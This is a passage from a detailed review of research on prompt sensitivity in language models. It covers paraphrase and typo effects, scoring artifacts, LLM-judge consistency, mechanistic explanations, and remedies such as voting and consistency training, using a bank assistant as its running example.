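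Among these eight models, the stronger ones therefore look steadier on maths and about the same on MMLU. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the models got different problems right, and many of Mistral-7B's correct answers may have been lucky. Comparing two models only on problems that both got right would settle the question. The more modest claim by Thakur and colleagues, that a high score from one wording can overstate a model's reliability, doesn't depend on how the models compare. GPT-OSS-20B scored 94.8% on one wording, but six in ten of those correct answers fail under at least one rewording in the set.

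### Medical questions

Rewording would matter most where a wrong answer can hurt someone, but the evidence from medicine is limited. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested five older models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and the medical model BioBERT, on 100 questions from a medical benchmark. According to the abstract, minor changes of phrasing can alter clinical advice, but the declines in the results table are small. For GPT-3.5, one measure falls from 99.2% with the original wording to 96.1% with synonyms and 94.2% with altered syntax.

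The paper's conclusion describes declines of this size as a loss of accuracy, but the figures match its "response rate", which it defines as the share of valid responses. A valid response can still give the wrong diagnosis, so it isn't clear how many diagnoses changed. A rate of 99.2% also can't come from 100 single replies, which give only whole percentages, and the paper doesn't explain the averaging. Some of the synonyms are doubtful too. Replacing "fever" with "pyrexia" is fine, but one example replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the sounds of the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it.

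The AMEGA results of Kostić and colleagues are better evidence, because AMEGA scores written answers against clinical guidelines and the models are newer. Synonyms lowered the average score by 1.25 out of 50, with a drop of 2.1 for GPT-5-mini and 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Synonyms could still cause a few dangerous changes in advice without lowering the average much.

### Answers that other software has to read

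If the bank's assistant passes requests to other software as well as talking to customers, for example to open a dispute about a fee, its output needs an exact format, not just the right content. Maiti and Chowdhury tested this in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* with four wordings of one instruction. Eight open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had to sort 4,000 short news texts into four categories and reply in JSON, a standard data format, with the category, a supporting phrase copied from the text and three key terms.

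Rewording the instruction mostly left the categories unchanged but often changed the format. Qwen2.5-7B met all the requirements in 50.3% of its replies with the original instruction, and in 0.7%, 58.0% and 8.1% with the three paraphrases. Llama-3-8B fell from 51.0% to 8.8% under one paraphrase, while Mistral-7B stayed between 40.8% and 43.5% under all four wordings. Each figure is an average of three runs of 4,000 texts at a temperature of 0.2, so chance can't explain differences this large.

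A test that checked only the category would have rated Qwen2.5-7B as stable, but a program that needed its JSON would have rejected nearly every reply under the first paraphrase. The limit of 150 tokens per reply may be part of the cause, since a wording that prompts the model to write an introduction could leave too little room for the JSON. Whatever the cause, the bank writes this instruction itself and can test it before use. The experiment also used no tools and only one step. An agent that takes many steps could fail more often, because one malformed message can stop the whole task, or less often, if its software detects the error and retries.

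### A paraphrase check on newer models

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, checked paraphrases on more recent models and found no clear effect. In one of their scenarios, an e-book reader falls into five centimetres of clean water where a healthy Labrador is standing, and the model has to say which it would deal with first. Models often chose the dog, although it was in no danger.

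To see whether this depended on the wording, the team had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite all 285 prompts, keeping the facts and the order of the two options. Two other models checked each rewrite for equivalence, and the team kept the 262 that both accepted. Four models then answered each version four times. The rate at which they put the person or animal first was:

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Change in points (95% interval) |
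|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69% | 11.74% | −2.96 (−6.30 to +0.28) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37% | 19.47% | +2.10 (−4.82 to +9.06) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70% | 15.65% | −1.05 (−5.64 to +3.78) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63% | 73.00% | −5.63 (−22.27 to +9.78) |

All four intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with no effect, but also with moderate effects and, for Jev (a model that outputs a choice instead of text), a drop of more than 20 points. The intervals are wide because the 262 prompts come from only 34 basic scenarios, and prompts from the same scenario tend to get similar answers.

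The rates also describe whole groups of prompts, so switches in opposite directions can cancel out. The check matches Brittlebench's finding that careful paraphrases don't shift averages much, but it doesn't show how many individual choices changed.

Another experiment in the paper offers weak evidence that wording can still matter. The team took conversations in which a model had already judged both risks correctly, reworded those judgments without changing their meaning, and let the model continue to its final choice. dots3-note-prev chose the side at greater risk in 97.1% of continuations with the original judgments and 91.4% with the reworded ones. The rate for Qwen3.5-27B barely changed, from 39.8% to 38.8%. The paper gives no uncertainty interval for these differences, so the drop of nearly 6 points for dots3-note-prev may be partly due to chance.

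## How much of the variation comes from the scoring

Rewording a prompt can change the form of a model's answer without changing its content. Suppose the bank's assistant replies "$25" under one template and "The charge is twenty-five dollars" under another. Both replies give the correct fee, but a scoring rule that requires the string "$25" gives the first a 1 and the second a 0, so the tester records a flip.

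Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artifact of rigid scoring. They say recent models mostly give the same answers under different templates, but the scoring makes the models look unstable.

### How scoring rules miss correct answers

Log-likelihood scoring can fail when none of the options is a likely next word. One template in the study asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option", so the most likely next word is "I". The probabilities of A, B, C and D are all low at that point, and their ranking may have little to do with the letter the model would have written a few words later. If the template ends in "Response:", the letter may well come first, and comparing the probabilities makes more sense.

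Two studies from 2024 support the view that some of the variation comes from scoring a model by its most probable first token. *My Answer is C* found that this token often misrepresents the answer the model goes on to write, and that it depends more on the prompt's format than the written answer does. *Look at the Text* also found written answers more robust than first tokens, except in Mistral, the only model whose first tokens matched its written answers. We would expect this exception if the mismatch causes the extra sensitivity.

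Many multiple-choice prompts end in "Answer:", and the score can even depend on how the tester's software tokenizes the space that follows. In *Mind the Gap*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense found that this choice alone changed accuracy by up to 11% and changed how the models ranked.

Written replies avoid these problems, but the tester then has to find the answer in them. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) gives an example where one extraction rule finds nothing in a reply, another takes an answer from the model's preliminary reasoning, and a third returns the text of an option instead of its letter. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), text patterns failed to find an answer in 8.1% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's replies on ARC-Challenge and 47.4% on MMLU-Pro. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the rates were 0% and 1.3%. Where extraction often fails, a template that changes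 how a model presents its answers could change its score a great deal, although these rates don't measure sensitivity to phrasing.

Scoring failures can also reverse a comparison between models. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on an open model, compares scoring by text patterns and by a model judge with human marking. The text patterns missed some answers in bold, italics or a box, and the resulting scores put Gemma-3-27B ahead of Qwen-3-32B on MMLU. Qwen was ahead under both human marking and the model judge.

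### Twelve templates and two ways of scoring

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used GPT-4o to help write 12 prompt templates shared by three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the Diamond subset of GPQA). Each of the three benchmarks with open answers (MATH, SimpleQA and NarrativeQA, which asks about stories) had its own 12 templates.

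The multiple-choice templates vary the instruction, the labels on the options and the form of the reply. They all keep the question's original wording, so the study doesn't test what happens when the bank's customers word their questions differently.

The conventional score used log-likelihoods for the multiple-choice benchmarks and word overlap with the reference answer for NarrativeQA. Word overlap gives "Fifty years" only half credit if the reference is "50 years". The alternative was a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the reference answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply matched the reference answer.

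On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points around a mean of 90%. With four options, 25% is what guessing would give. But the judged scores show that Gemma 2 could answer about 90% of the questions under every template, so the low score must come from the method and not from missing knowledge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores. This must be a mistake, since 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points can't lie more than about 2.5 points apart.)

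The judge also made rankings of the models more stable. The average rank correlations between templates were:

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Only the first two columns of figures are directly comparable. The figures in the last column are higher partly because the commercial models are stronger. If three models always beat the other four, the expected correlation is 0.75 even if the order within each group is random. On GPQA-Diamond, the order of the four open models remained fairly unstable even with the judge.

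In the multiple-choice comparison, the judge marks a written reply, while log-likelihood scoring doesn't have the model write one, so some of the improvement may come from letting the model answer in its own way rather than from more flexible marking. NarrativeQA is a cleaner test because both methods mark written replies. The paper's table shows the correlation among four models rising from 0.59 to 0.87 on NarrativeQA, although its text gives the first figure as 0.40.

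On MATH, a rule-based scorer did as well as the judge, with a correlation of 0.96 under both. The rules simplify mathematical expressions and check whether they are equivalent, so 1/2 and 0.5 can count as the same answer. Hua and colleagues conclude that careful rules can be as stable as a judge. But the MATH templates were also easier to handle, because they differ mainly in labels such as "Problem" and "Task", and all include solved examples, which can show the model how to present its answer.

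The choice of judge made little difference on ARC-Challenge, with one exception. The standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores was 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini marked its replies, but 2.0 when Gemini marked them itself. Most of Gemini's apparent sensitivity in the main results for this benchmark therefore came from the judging.

Older models show the same pattern, with Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation falling from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge did the scoring. This casts some doubt on the largest earlier figures, such as the 76-point spread that Sclar and colleagues found for LLaMA-2-13B by ranking options by probability. But Hua and colleagues didn't rescore those layouts, so their results don't show how much of that spread would remain.

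### Stable averages and changing answers

To check the judge, three students marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model's replies under all 12 templates. Their marks also show how often the template changed whether an answer was correct:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
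| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But 27% of the questions got both right and wrong answers, and on GPQA-Diamond 48% did. A scoring rule didn't cause these flips, because people marked the replies, and neither did random sampling, because the models used deterministic decoding.

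Two randomly chosen templates disagree on a question much less often than 12 templates do, because a single flip among the 12 counts as disagreement. Hua and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 between templates on the ARC-Challenge sample. If accuracy there was about 90%, as on the whole benchmark, two templates disagreed on about 4% of the questions ((1 − 0.77) × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1). On GPQA-Diamond, where kappa was 0.67, they disagreed on at most 16%.

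Disagreement of this size is compatible with Gemma 2's very stable average. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, two templates with 4% disagreement would differ on 40 questions. If each is equally likely to favour either template, the two scores will typically differ by about √40, or 6 questions. This corresponds to a standard deviation across templates of just under 0.5 points, close to the one observed. The templates may therefore have changed which questions Gemma 2 answered correctly but had no overall effect on its accuracy.

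Some of the flips are less worrying than others. Gemma 2 is small for a model answering graduate-level science questions, so many of the GPQA-Diamond flips may be changes from one guess to another. On NarrativeQA, the students agreed less with one another (kappa 0.69), so inconsistent marking could explain some of the changes. On MATH, the solved examples changed along with the template. With 50 questions per benchmark, each percentage is also uncertain by up to about 14 points either way.

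Hua and colleagues' claim about averages holds up for these models and templates, because most of the large swings disappeared when the scoring improved. Their broader claim, that the template hardly affects whether an answer is correct, doesn't fit their own annotations.

BenchDrift gives further reason to doubt the broader claim. Its judge accepts "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer, yet Thakur and colleagues found that rewording a problem could turn a large share of correct answers into wrong ones. The exact numbers depend on which models check the rewordings and mark the answers, but the average loss was at least a third of all problems in every rerun with other models.

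### Judges are sensitive to their own instructions

A model judge also works from a prompt, and its verdicts can depend on how a tester words it. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge marked every item under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO". It also marked the item again under an unchanged instruction. The difference between its agreement across wordings and its agreement with itself estimates the cost of rewording:

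| Judge's task | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

These averages exclude judges that agreed with themselves on less than 90% of the items in a task, because such judges have less agreement to lose and can look falsely stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues considered 2 points the smallest important loss. The losses for coherence and truth were clearly larger, even after they allowed for similarities between models from the same company. Judges also differed widely. On the true-or-false task, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.6 points and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 lost 11.4. The study includes no OpenAI models.

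Much of the large loss for coherence comes from the five-point scale. When the team grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. A reworded instruction often moves a rating by one step on the scale, which may matter little to someone who only needs to know whether a summary is good.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports much larger effects. It covers five judge models, each given the original instruction and four rewordings, in 825 combinations of model, instruction, dataset and task. When the instruction stayed the same, agreement between repeated runs (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.89. When the instruction was reworded, agreement fell to 0.24 according to the text, although the average in the main table is 0.40. Ten people who marked items under the same sets of instructions reached 0.80, so the rewordings affected the models more than the people.

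The drop in agreement may overstate the effect of paraphrasing. Fleiss' kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a full disagreement, just like 1 and 5, and most of the tasks used scales of five or ten points. Some paired instructions may also differ slightly in meaning. In one pair, the criterion is "understandable" in one version and "clear and easy to comprehend" in the other, and a response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend.

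Marking an answer against a reference is the task most like the one Hua and colleagues gave their judge, though here the scale has five points. The average kappa was 0.47, but it ranged from 0.20 for a Qwen3 model to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B, whose verdicts were almost as consistent as with an unchanged instruction. A tester can thus avoid much of the problem by choosing the right judge, but has to measure the judges' consistency to find it.

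Rewording the judge's instruction can also change which model ranks first. On answers to SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, 43.3% of the rank positions of four models changed between instructions, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. On one dialogue benchmark, the ranking never changed, even though the judges' individual ratings on that type of task were among the least consistent in the study. Inconsistent ratings can still produce a stable ranking if the models' average scores are far enough apart.

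*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that switching to an equivalent instruction changed a judge's majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 49%.

None of this overturns the result about averages. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the same instructions for all 12 templates of a benchmark, so rewording those instructions can't explain why the scores were so similar. The student markers agreed almost perfectly with the judge on the multiple-choice benchmarks (Cohen's kappa of 0.98 to 1.00), so it's unlikely that those scores looked similar because the judge accepted almost any reply. Agreement was lower on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, so the result is less secure there.

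A judge's sensitivity to the wording of its instructions matters more when two testers use different instructions, because their scores may not be comparable, and when there is no reference answer. *Eliminating Discriminative Shortcuts in Multiple Choice Evaluations with Answer Matching* treats judging with and without a reference as separate methods. The bank needs both. Checking a reply against "$25" is a simple comparison, but the wording can have more effect when the judge must decide whether four friendly sentences amount to declining investment advice.

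Even when a model judges the answers, software still has to extract the verdict from its reply. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, 43% of one Claude Sonnet judge's replies didn't have the required form when it was choosing between responses. That judge completed only part of the task, and most other judges had rates below 5%. Almost no verdicts on coherence were malformed, so malformed verdicts can't explain the loss of agreement there.

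### When a format failure is a real failure

Whether a format failure is an artifact depends on who or what will read the reply. If software never extracts a right answer from a wrong reply, then

strict score = share of replies with the right content × share of those that the software can read

Suppose two templates each produce replies with the right content 90% of the time, but the software can read 98% of the correct replies under the first and only 60% under the second. The strict scores are 88% and 54%. If customers read the replies, the 34-point difference is a scoring artifact. If the replies go to a program that opens disputes, 46% of requests will fail under the second template, although a lenient judge would mark only 10% as wrong.

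In Maiti and Chowdhury's experiment, one paraphrase of an instruction left almost none of Qwen2.5-7B's replies in the required format, though the categories in them hardly changed. The argument that such variation is an artifact of scoring doesn't apply to a product that needs replies in that format. It also doesn't apply to a product that chooses among options by their probabilities, as a message classifier might, because the log-likelihood score measures what that product does.

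*EuroLLM-22B* recommends testing formatting separately, so that it doesn't distort scores for other abilities. The bank could do this by having a judge mark the content of each reply and running the real software on the same reply. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between format constraints, which make answers easier to extract, and free-form replies, which let models reason better. A strict format could raise the share of replies that the software can read but lower the share with the right content.

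## Why wording changes the answer and what reduces the effect

Better scoring removes many of the large differences in results between templates, but some answers still change with the template even when people grade them. Biases towards certain labels and recent examples partly explain why the order of examples matters. Researchers have proposed other reasons why typing errors and rewording change results. They have tested these ideas mostly on small open models, because the tests require reading or changing a model's internal values, which companies rarely allow for their largest models.

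### Typing errors change the tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, not letters. A tokenizer splits the text using a fixed vocabulary in which most common words have their own token. "Problem" may be a single token, but the tokenizer might have to build "porblem" from "por", "ble" and "m". Swapping two letters in a word that a person would still recognize can therefore give the model a different and longer sequence.

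Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested whether this splitting explains why typos lower accuracy. They put typos in 10% of the words in each question, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. For comparison, they added fillers such as "um" to questions without typos. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with replaced letters and to 56.9% with swapped letters, but scored 84.0% with fillers. Fillers also lengthen the prompt, so length alone doesn't explain the losses.

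A more closely controlled comparison is less convincing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4% on 500 clean questions, 66.2% with harmless padding and 64.2% with wrong-key typos that added the same number of tokens as the padding. The 2-point gap between padding and typos could be due to chance. Swapped letters split words as much as wrong-key typos did, but the model still scored 68.2% with them. In the main experiment, swapped letters had lowered its score by 28 points, so this comparison doesn't reproduce whatever caused that larger loss.

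Zhu and colleagues also analysed 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. The odds of a wrong answer nearly doubled with a one-standard-deviation increase in splitting. But the share of damaged words varied from 5% to 30%, and heavier damage removes more information as well as splitting more words, so splitting may not account for the whole increase.

Some of the losses in maths come from edits that change the problem's meaning. If a swap turns 48 apples into 84, a model that correctly solves the new problem gets no credit. In a sample of 237 cases with swapped characters, 77% of correct answers became wrong when the swap changed a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. The 33% is the better guide to sensitivity. If a bank customer mistypes the amount she paid, no assistant can recover the right figure from her message alone.

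### Familiar wording

Splitting a word seems to do little harm if the pieces are familiar. Zhu and colleagues imitated the errors of scanning software, which confuses characters that look alike, and of speech recognition, which confuses words that sound alike. Llama-3.3-70B then answered 100 GSM8K questions in each condition:

| Errors | Words affected | Splitting score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
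| None | 0% | 0 | 95% |
| Speech recognition | 20% | 0 | 94% |
| Scanning | 20% | 0.154 | 93% |
| Wrong keys | 10% | 0.035 | 90% |
| Swapped letters | 10% | 0.048 | 79% |

Scanning errors split words about three times as much as swapped letters did, but lowered scores by 2 points instead of 16. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors leave pieces that appeared in the model's training data. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't measure how often each piece appeared there, and swapped digits could explain some of the gap.

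Familiarity may also matter for whole sentences. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement in its input is true. Haller and others (2025), in *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle*, found that this internal signal of truth weakens as a statement's wording becomes less familiar. If "The late fee is $25" was common in a model's training data, the model might therefore represent the same fact less clearly when given "Paying late sets you back $25". This would help explain why GPT-4o's standard-language paraphrases did so little harm in Brittlebench. But a probe shows only what can be detected in a model's activity, so the weaker signal may accompany the wrong answers without causing them.

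### Attention to damaged words

A language model updates its representation of each token in a prompt with information from other tokens. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much comes from each. Zhu and colleagues propose that damaged tokens draw attention away from the evidence the model needs, and they measured the share of attention that went to those tokens. With swapped letters in 10% of words, the share was 31% in Qwen3.5-9B, 19% in Gemma-2-9B, 12% in Mistral-7B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's share is about what we would expect if damaged words got no extra attention. A larger share also didn't mean a larger drop in accuracy. In Llama, damaged tokens received less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about passages, but accuracy fell much further on GSM8K.

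To find out what the damage does, the team ran each model on clean and misspelled versions of the same GSM8K questions. They then repeated the misspelled run with parts copied from the clean one. They copied the attention pattern, the vectors that represent the tokens, or both. The share of the lost accuracy that came back was:

| Copied from the clean run | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
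|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −41% | −25% | −59% |
| Token vectors | +56% | +25% | −27% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% |

Restoring the correct attention alone made results worse, perhaps because the model then attended to the right places while they still held the wrong information. Restoring both improved results for all three models, but those for Qwen3.5-9B were too uncertain to interpret. Most of the other figures are also rough, because each condition had only 100 questions.

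The recovery with both parts is unsurprising because together they supply most of what the model would have received from the clean prompt. The result for token vectors alone is harder to interpret. If a misspelled word was split into three fragments, the procedure could copy the clean word's vector into all three positions, and this repetition may itself have disrupted the model's processing. In another test, reducing attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy on GSM8K by up to 31 points, so models seem to use the fragments to work out the intended word.

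### How far apart a model places equivalent prompts

Paraphrases without typing errors need a more general explanation. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat a model as a mathematical function. At each layer, the model represents a prompt as a list of numbers, h, called a hidden state, from which the remaining layers compute the probability of the next token, y. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts. A first-order Taylor expansion uses the function's slope at h₀ to estimate its value at h₁:

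log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which gives the change in log-probability for a small change in each number in h₀. The size of the estimated difference can't exceed the length of the gradient times the distance between the hidden states:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖ (approximately)

If the gradient has length 0.05 and the two prompts' states are 10 apart, the log-probability of the correct answer can differ by at most 0.5 between the prompts. One prompt could then make the correct answer up to e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable as the other does. A model could keep this limit low by giving equivalent prompts states that are close together.

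Liu and Chu found that language models move equivalent prompts apart. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between them grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the limit still rose. By contrast, an image classifier moved pictures of the same class closer together over most of its layers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team scaled the image classifier's vectors to equal length before measuring distances but didn't scale the language models' vectors. Some of the growth may therefore reflect larger numbers in later layers.

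A high limit doesn't mean that the answers will differ, because two hidden states can be far apart in a direction that has no effect on y. The approximation is also reliable only over short distances, and 70 may be too far.

A more direct test replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the model. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without the replacement, or about twelvefold in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through reduced the difference to 1.66, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, or about twofold. This supports the account, but some reduction was almost inevitable because the remaining layers received more similar inputs. None of the 11 models had more than 4 billion parameters.

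Liu and Chu also found that, in nearly all the models, the template explained more of the variation in the correct option's raw score than the question did. This fits the evidence on scoring, since a template can make every option letter more likely without changing which one scores highest.

Even a prompt's irrelevant content can affect accuracy. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a model write instructions about tone, persona or ritual, and forbade words related to the task. They kept the instructions that gave the highest accuracy on practice questions and had the model vary them. The resulting prompts gave Qwen3.5-27B an average of 73.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for a standard request to reason step by step. A Llama model gained much less, from 35.9% to 37.7%. Qwen's GSM8K scores under the standard prompts were low for a model of its size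 (47% to 83%), so some of its gain may come from replies that were easier to score.

### Correcting the prompt or averaging over phrasings

The simplest remedy for typing errors would be to correct them before the model reads the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 100 questions per condition. On BoolQ prompts with wrong-key typos, a spellchecker recovered 3 of the 10 points of accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B had lost. On prompts with swapped letters, it lowered accuracy further because it sometimes chose a different valid word. When Llama-3.1-8B corrected the prompts, its BoolQ accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passages that the questions depended on. The larger Llama-3.3-70B fully restored accuracy in only one of four conditions. The team didn't test a leading commercial model as the corrector.

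Another option is to put the same request to the model in several ways and combine the answers. Suppose the bank's software rewords each customer's question five times and takes a majority vote. If each rewording independently has a 90% chance of producing a right answer, the vote is right 99% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the vote is right 32% of the time. Voting makes answers more consistent, including some wrong ones. This may be why GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changed when Faghih and colleagues took the majority verdict over paraphrases.

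Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested averaging on models that watch a video of a robot and score its progress towards a goal from 1 to 5. Such scores can serve as rewards for training robots. In one example, the score changed from 1 to 5 when "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" became "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The team measured how often different paraphrases gave the same video both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5). For GPT-5.1, the rate was 15% when the paraphrases used synonyms and 30% when they changed a description of the action into a description of the result, or the reverse.

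For the averaging test, five further variants of each paraphrase were generated and the scores averaged. This reduced both contradictions and prediction errors for all five models tested, across all three types of rewording. Contradictions may have fallen partly because an average is more likely to land near 3, which counts as neither failing nor passing. Some contradictions remained, and each score required at least five times as many calls to the model. Averaging involves no training, so it isn't tied to particular types of rewording, but it can only help if the variants differ in ways that affect the score.

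### Training for consistency

Training can avoid the extra calls. Jeung and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with a penalty that grows with the variance of its scores across paraphrases:

loss = prediction error + λ × variance of the scores across paraphrases

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Contradictions fell from 7.6% to 4.2% of videos with synonyms, from 16.8% to 4.8% with altered syntax, and from 20.0% to 5.7% when the description switched between action and result. But the comparison is with a model that had no training on robot scores. RoboReward-4B, a dedicated reward model, had rates of 3.4%, 7.2% and 8.6%, so much of the improvement may come from learning the task. The results cover the benchmark's three types of rewording and don't include one that the team deliberately left out of training.

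Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, took a different approach. They turned 11,842 multiple-choice questions into true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, and wrote three paraphrases in each format. A model "solved" a format if it got at least two of the three right. They then compared training on all four formats with training on multiple-choice questions alone, using the open model GLM4-9B:

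| Training | Amount of data | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 1.9 | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| All formats for 30% of questions, chosen at random | 1.9 | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| All formats for every question | 4.0 | 92.2% | 19.6% |

The amounts are relative to one set of multiple-choice training data. More multiple-choice training didn't increase the share solved in all four formats, so the gain came from the variety of formats. Using several formats for only 30% of the questions produced about two thirds of that gain. Choosing the questions whose results differed most between formats raised the share solved in all four slightly further, to 17.8%.

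The trained model still failed in at least one format on most of the questions it could solve in another. This is partly expected, because recognising a true statement is easier than recalling an answer, and a model that guesses on true-or-false questions gets half of them right. Without this training, the larger GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of questions in all four formats, more than the trained 9-billion-parameter model. Larger models aren't reliably more consistent, though, and in the robot experiments those in the Qwen and Gemma families tended to contradict themselves more often than smaller ones.

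There is also no evidence that the consistency carries over to new formats, because Liu and colleagues measured it only on the four formats used in training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, accuracy on open questions rose from 23.4% to 24.6%, with smaller gains on the other formats. That benchmark doesn't give the same question in several formats, so the test couldn't measure consistency.

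### Training on many templates

Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), reports a stricter test of whether training carries over. Sadrieh trained models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 datasets with different tasks and their own templates.

In these tests, choosing a better template would have closed less than half of the average gap between the best and worst templates for individual questions. On average, 54% of that gap came from templates that helped some questions and hurt others. This share was lower in the larger models, falling from 66% in the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 41% in the 8-billion-parameter version.

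Sadrieh also studied training on several templates at once. Each template produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every parameter, and ordinary training averages these gradients. For 57% of the parameters in Llama-3.2-1B, at least two templates' gradients had opposite signs. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

Sadrieh therefore combined the gradients in another way, called Prompt-TIES:

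1. For each template, set the smallest 20% of the adjustments to zero.
2. For each parameter, choose the direction with the larger total adjustment.
3. Average only the adjustments in that direction.

If three templates give adjustments of +3, +2 and −1 to a parameter, the ordinary average is 1.33. Prompt-TIES leaves out the −1 and averages the other two to get 2.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops adjustments at random in the first step and scales up the rest to compensate.

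Both methods nearly halved the variance across templates for individual questions, with little loss of accuracy, in the two small models that Sadrieh trained in full. The claim doesn't extend to the two 8-billion-parameter models, for which Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights. Training on more templates alone gave the highest accuracy but didn't reliably reduce this variance. Two methods that reward similar outputs or similar internal representations for equivalent prompts also didn't reliably reduce it, and their benefits didn't transfer from the training data to the new tasks.

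The method's main drawback is memory use, because it has to store a separate gradient for each template. Datasets had between 4 and 15 templates. The results are the best evidence here that a training remedy can work on unfamiliar templates. But the training and test templates came from the same collection, and the study didn't test typing errors or customers' own wordings. The main score measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with the reference answer, so part of the gain may come from more uniform replies.

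### Whether reasoning first helps

A model that reasons before it answers has a chance to notice a spelling mistake or work out what an odd phrase means. Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and with it set to high, on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks:

| Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Wrong keys | 81.5% | 75.8% |
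| Swapped letters | 85.8% | 81.8% |

Reasoning made the losses larger on average, but not on every test. When the typing errors came from hitting wrong keys, reasoning increased the loss from 6 to 23 points on HellaSwag, which asks the model to choose how a passage continues, and reduced it from 16 to 8 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physics. With so few questions, some of these differences could be chance. On GSM8K, a typing error can also change a number in the question, and a model that reasons carefully from the changed number will reach an answer that counts as wrong.

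Reasoning can make a model more accurate on altered questions even when it increases the accuracy lost to the alteration. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 42% to 90% on clean questions and from 40% to 70% on questions with swapped letters, so the loss from swapping letters grew from 2 to 20 points. In Brittlebench, however, reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's losses from word-level changes.

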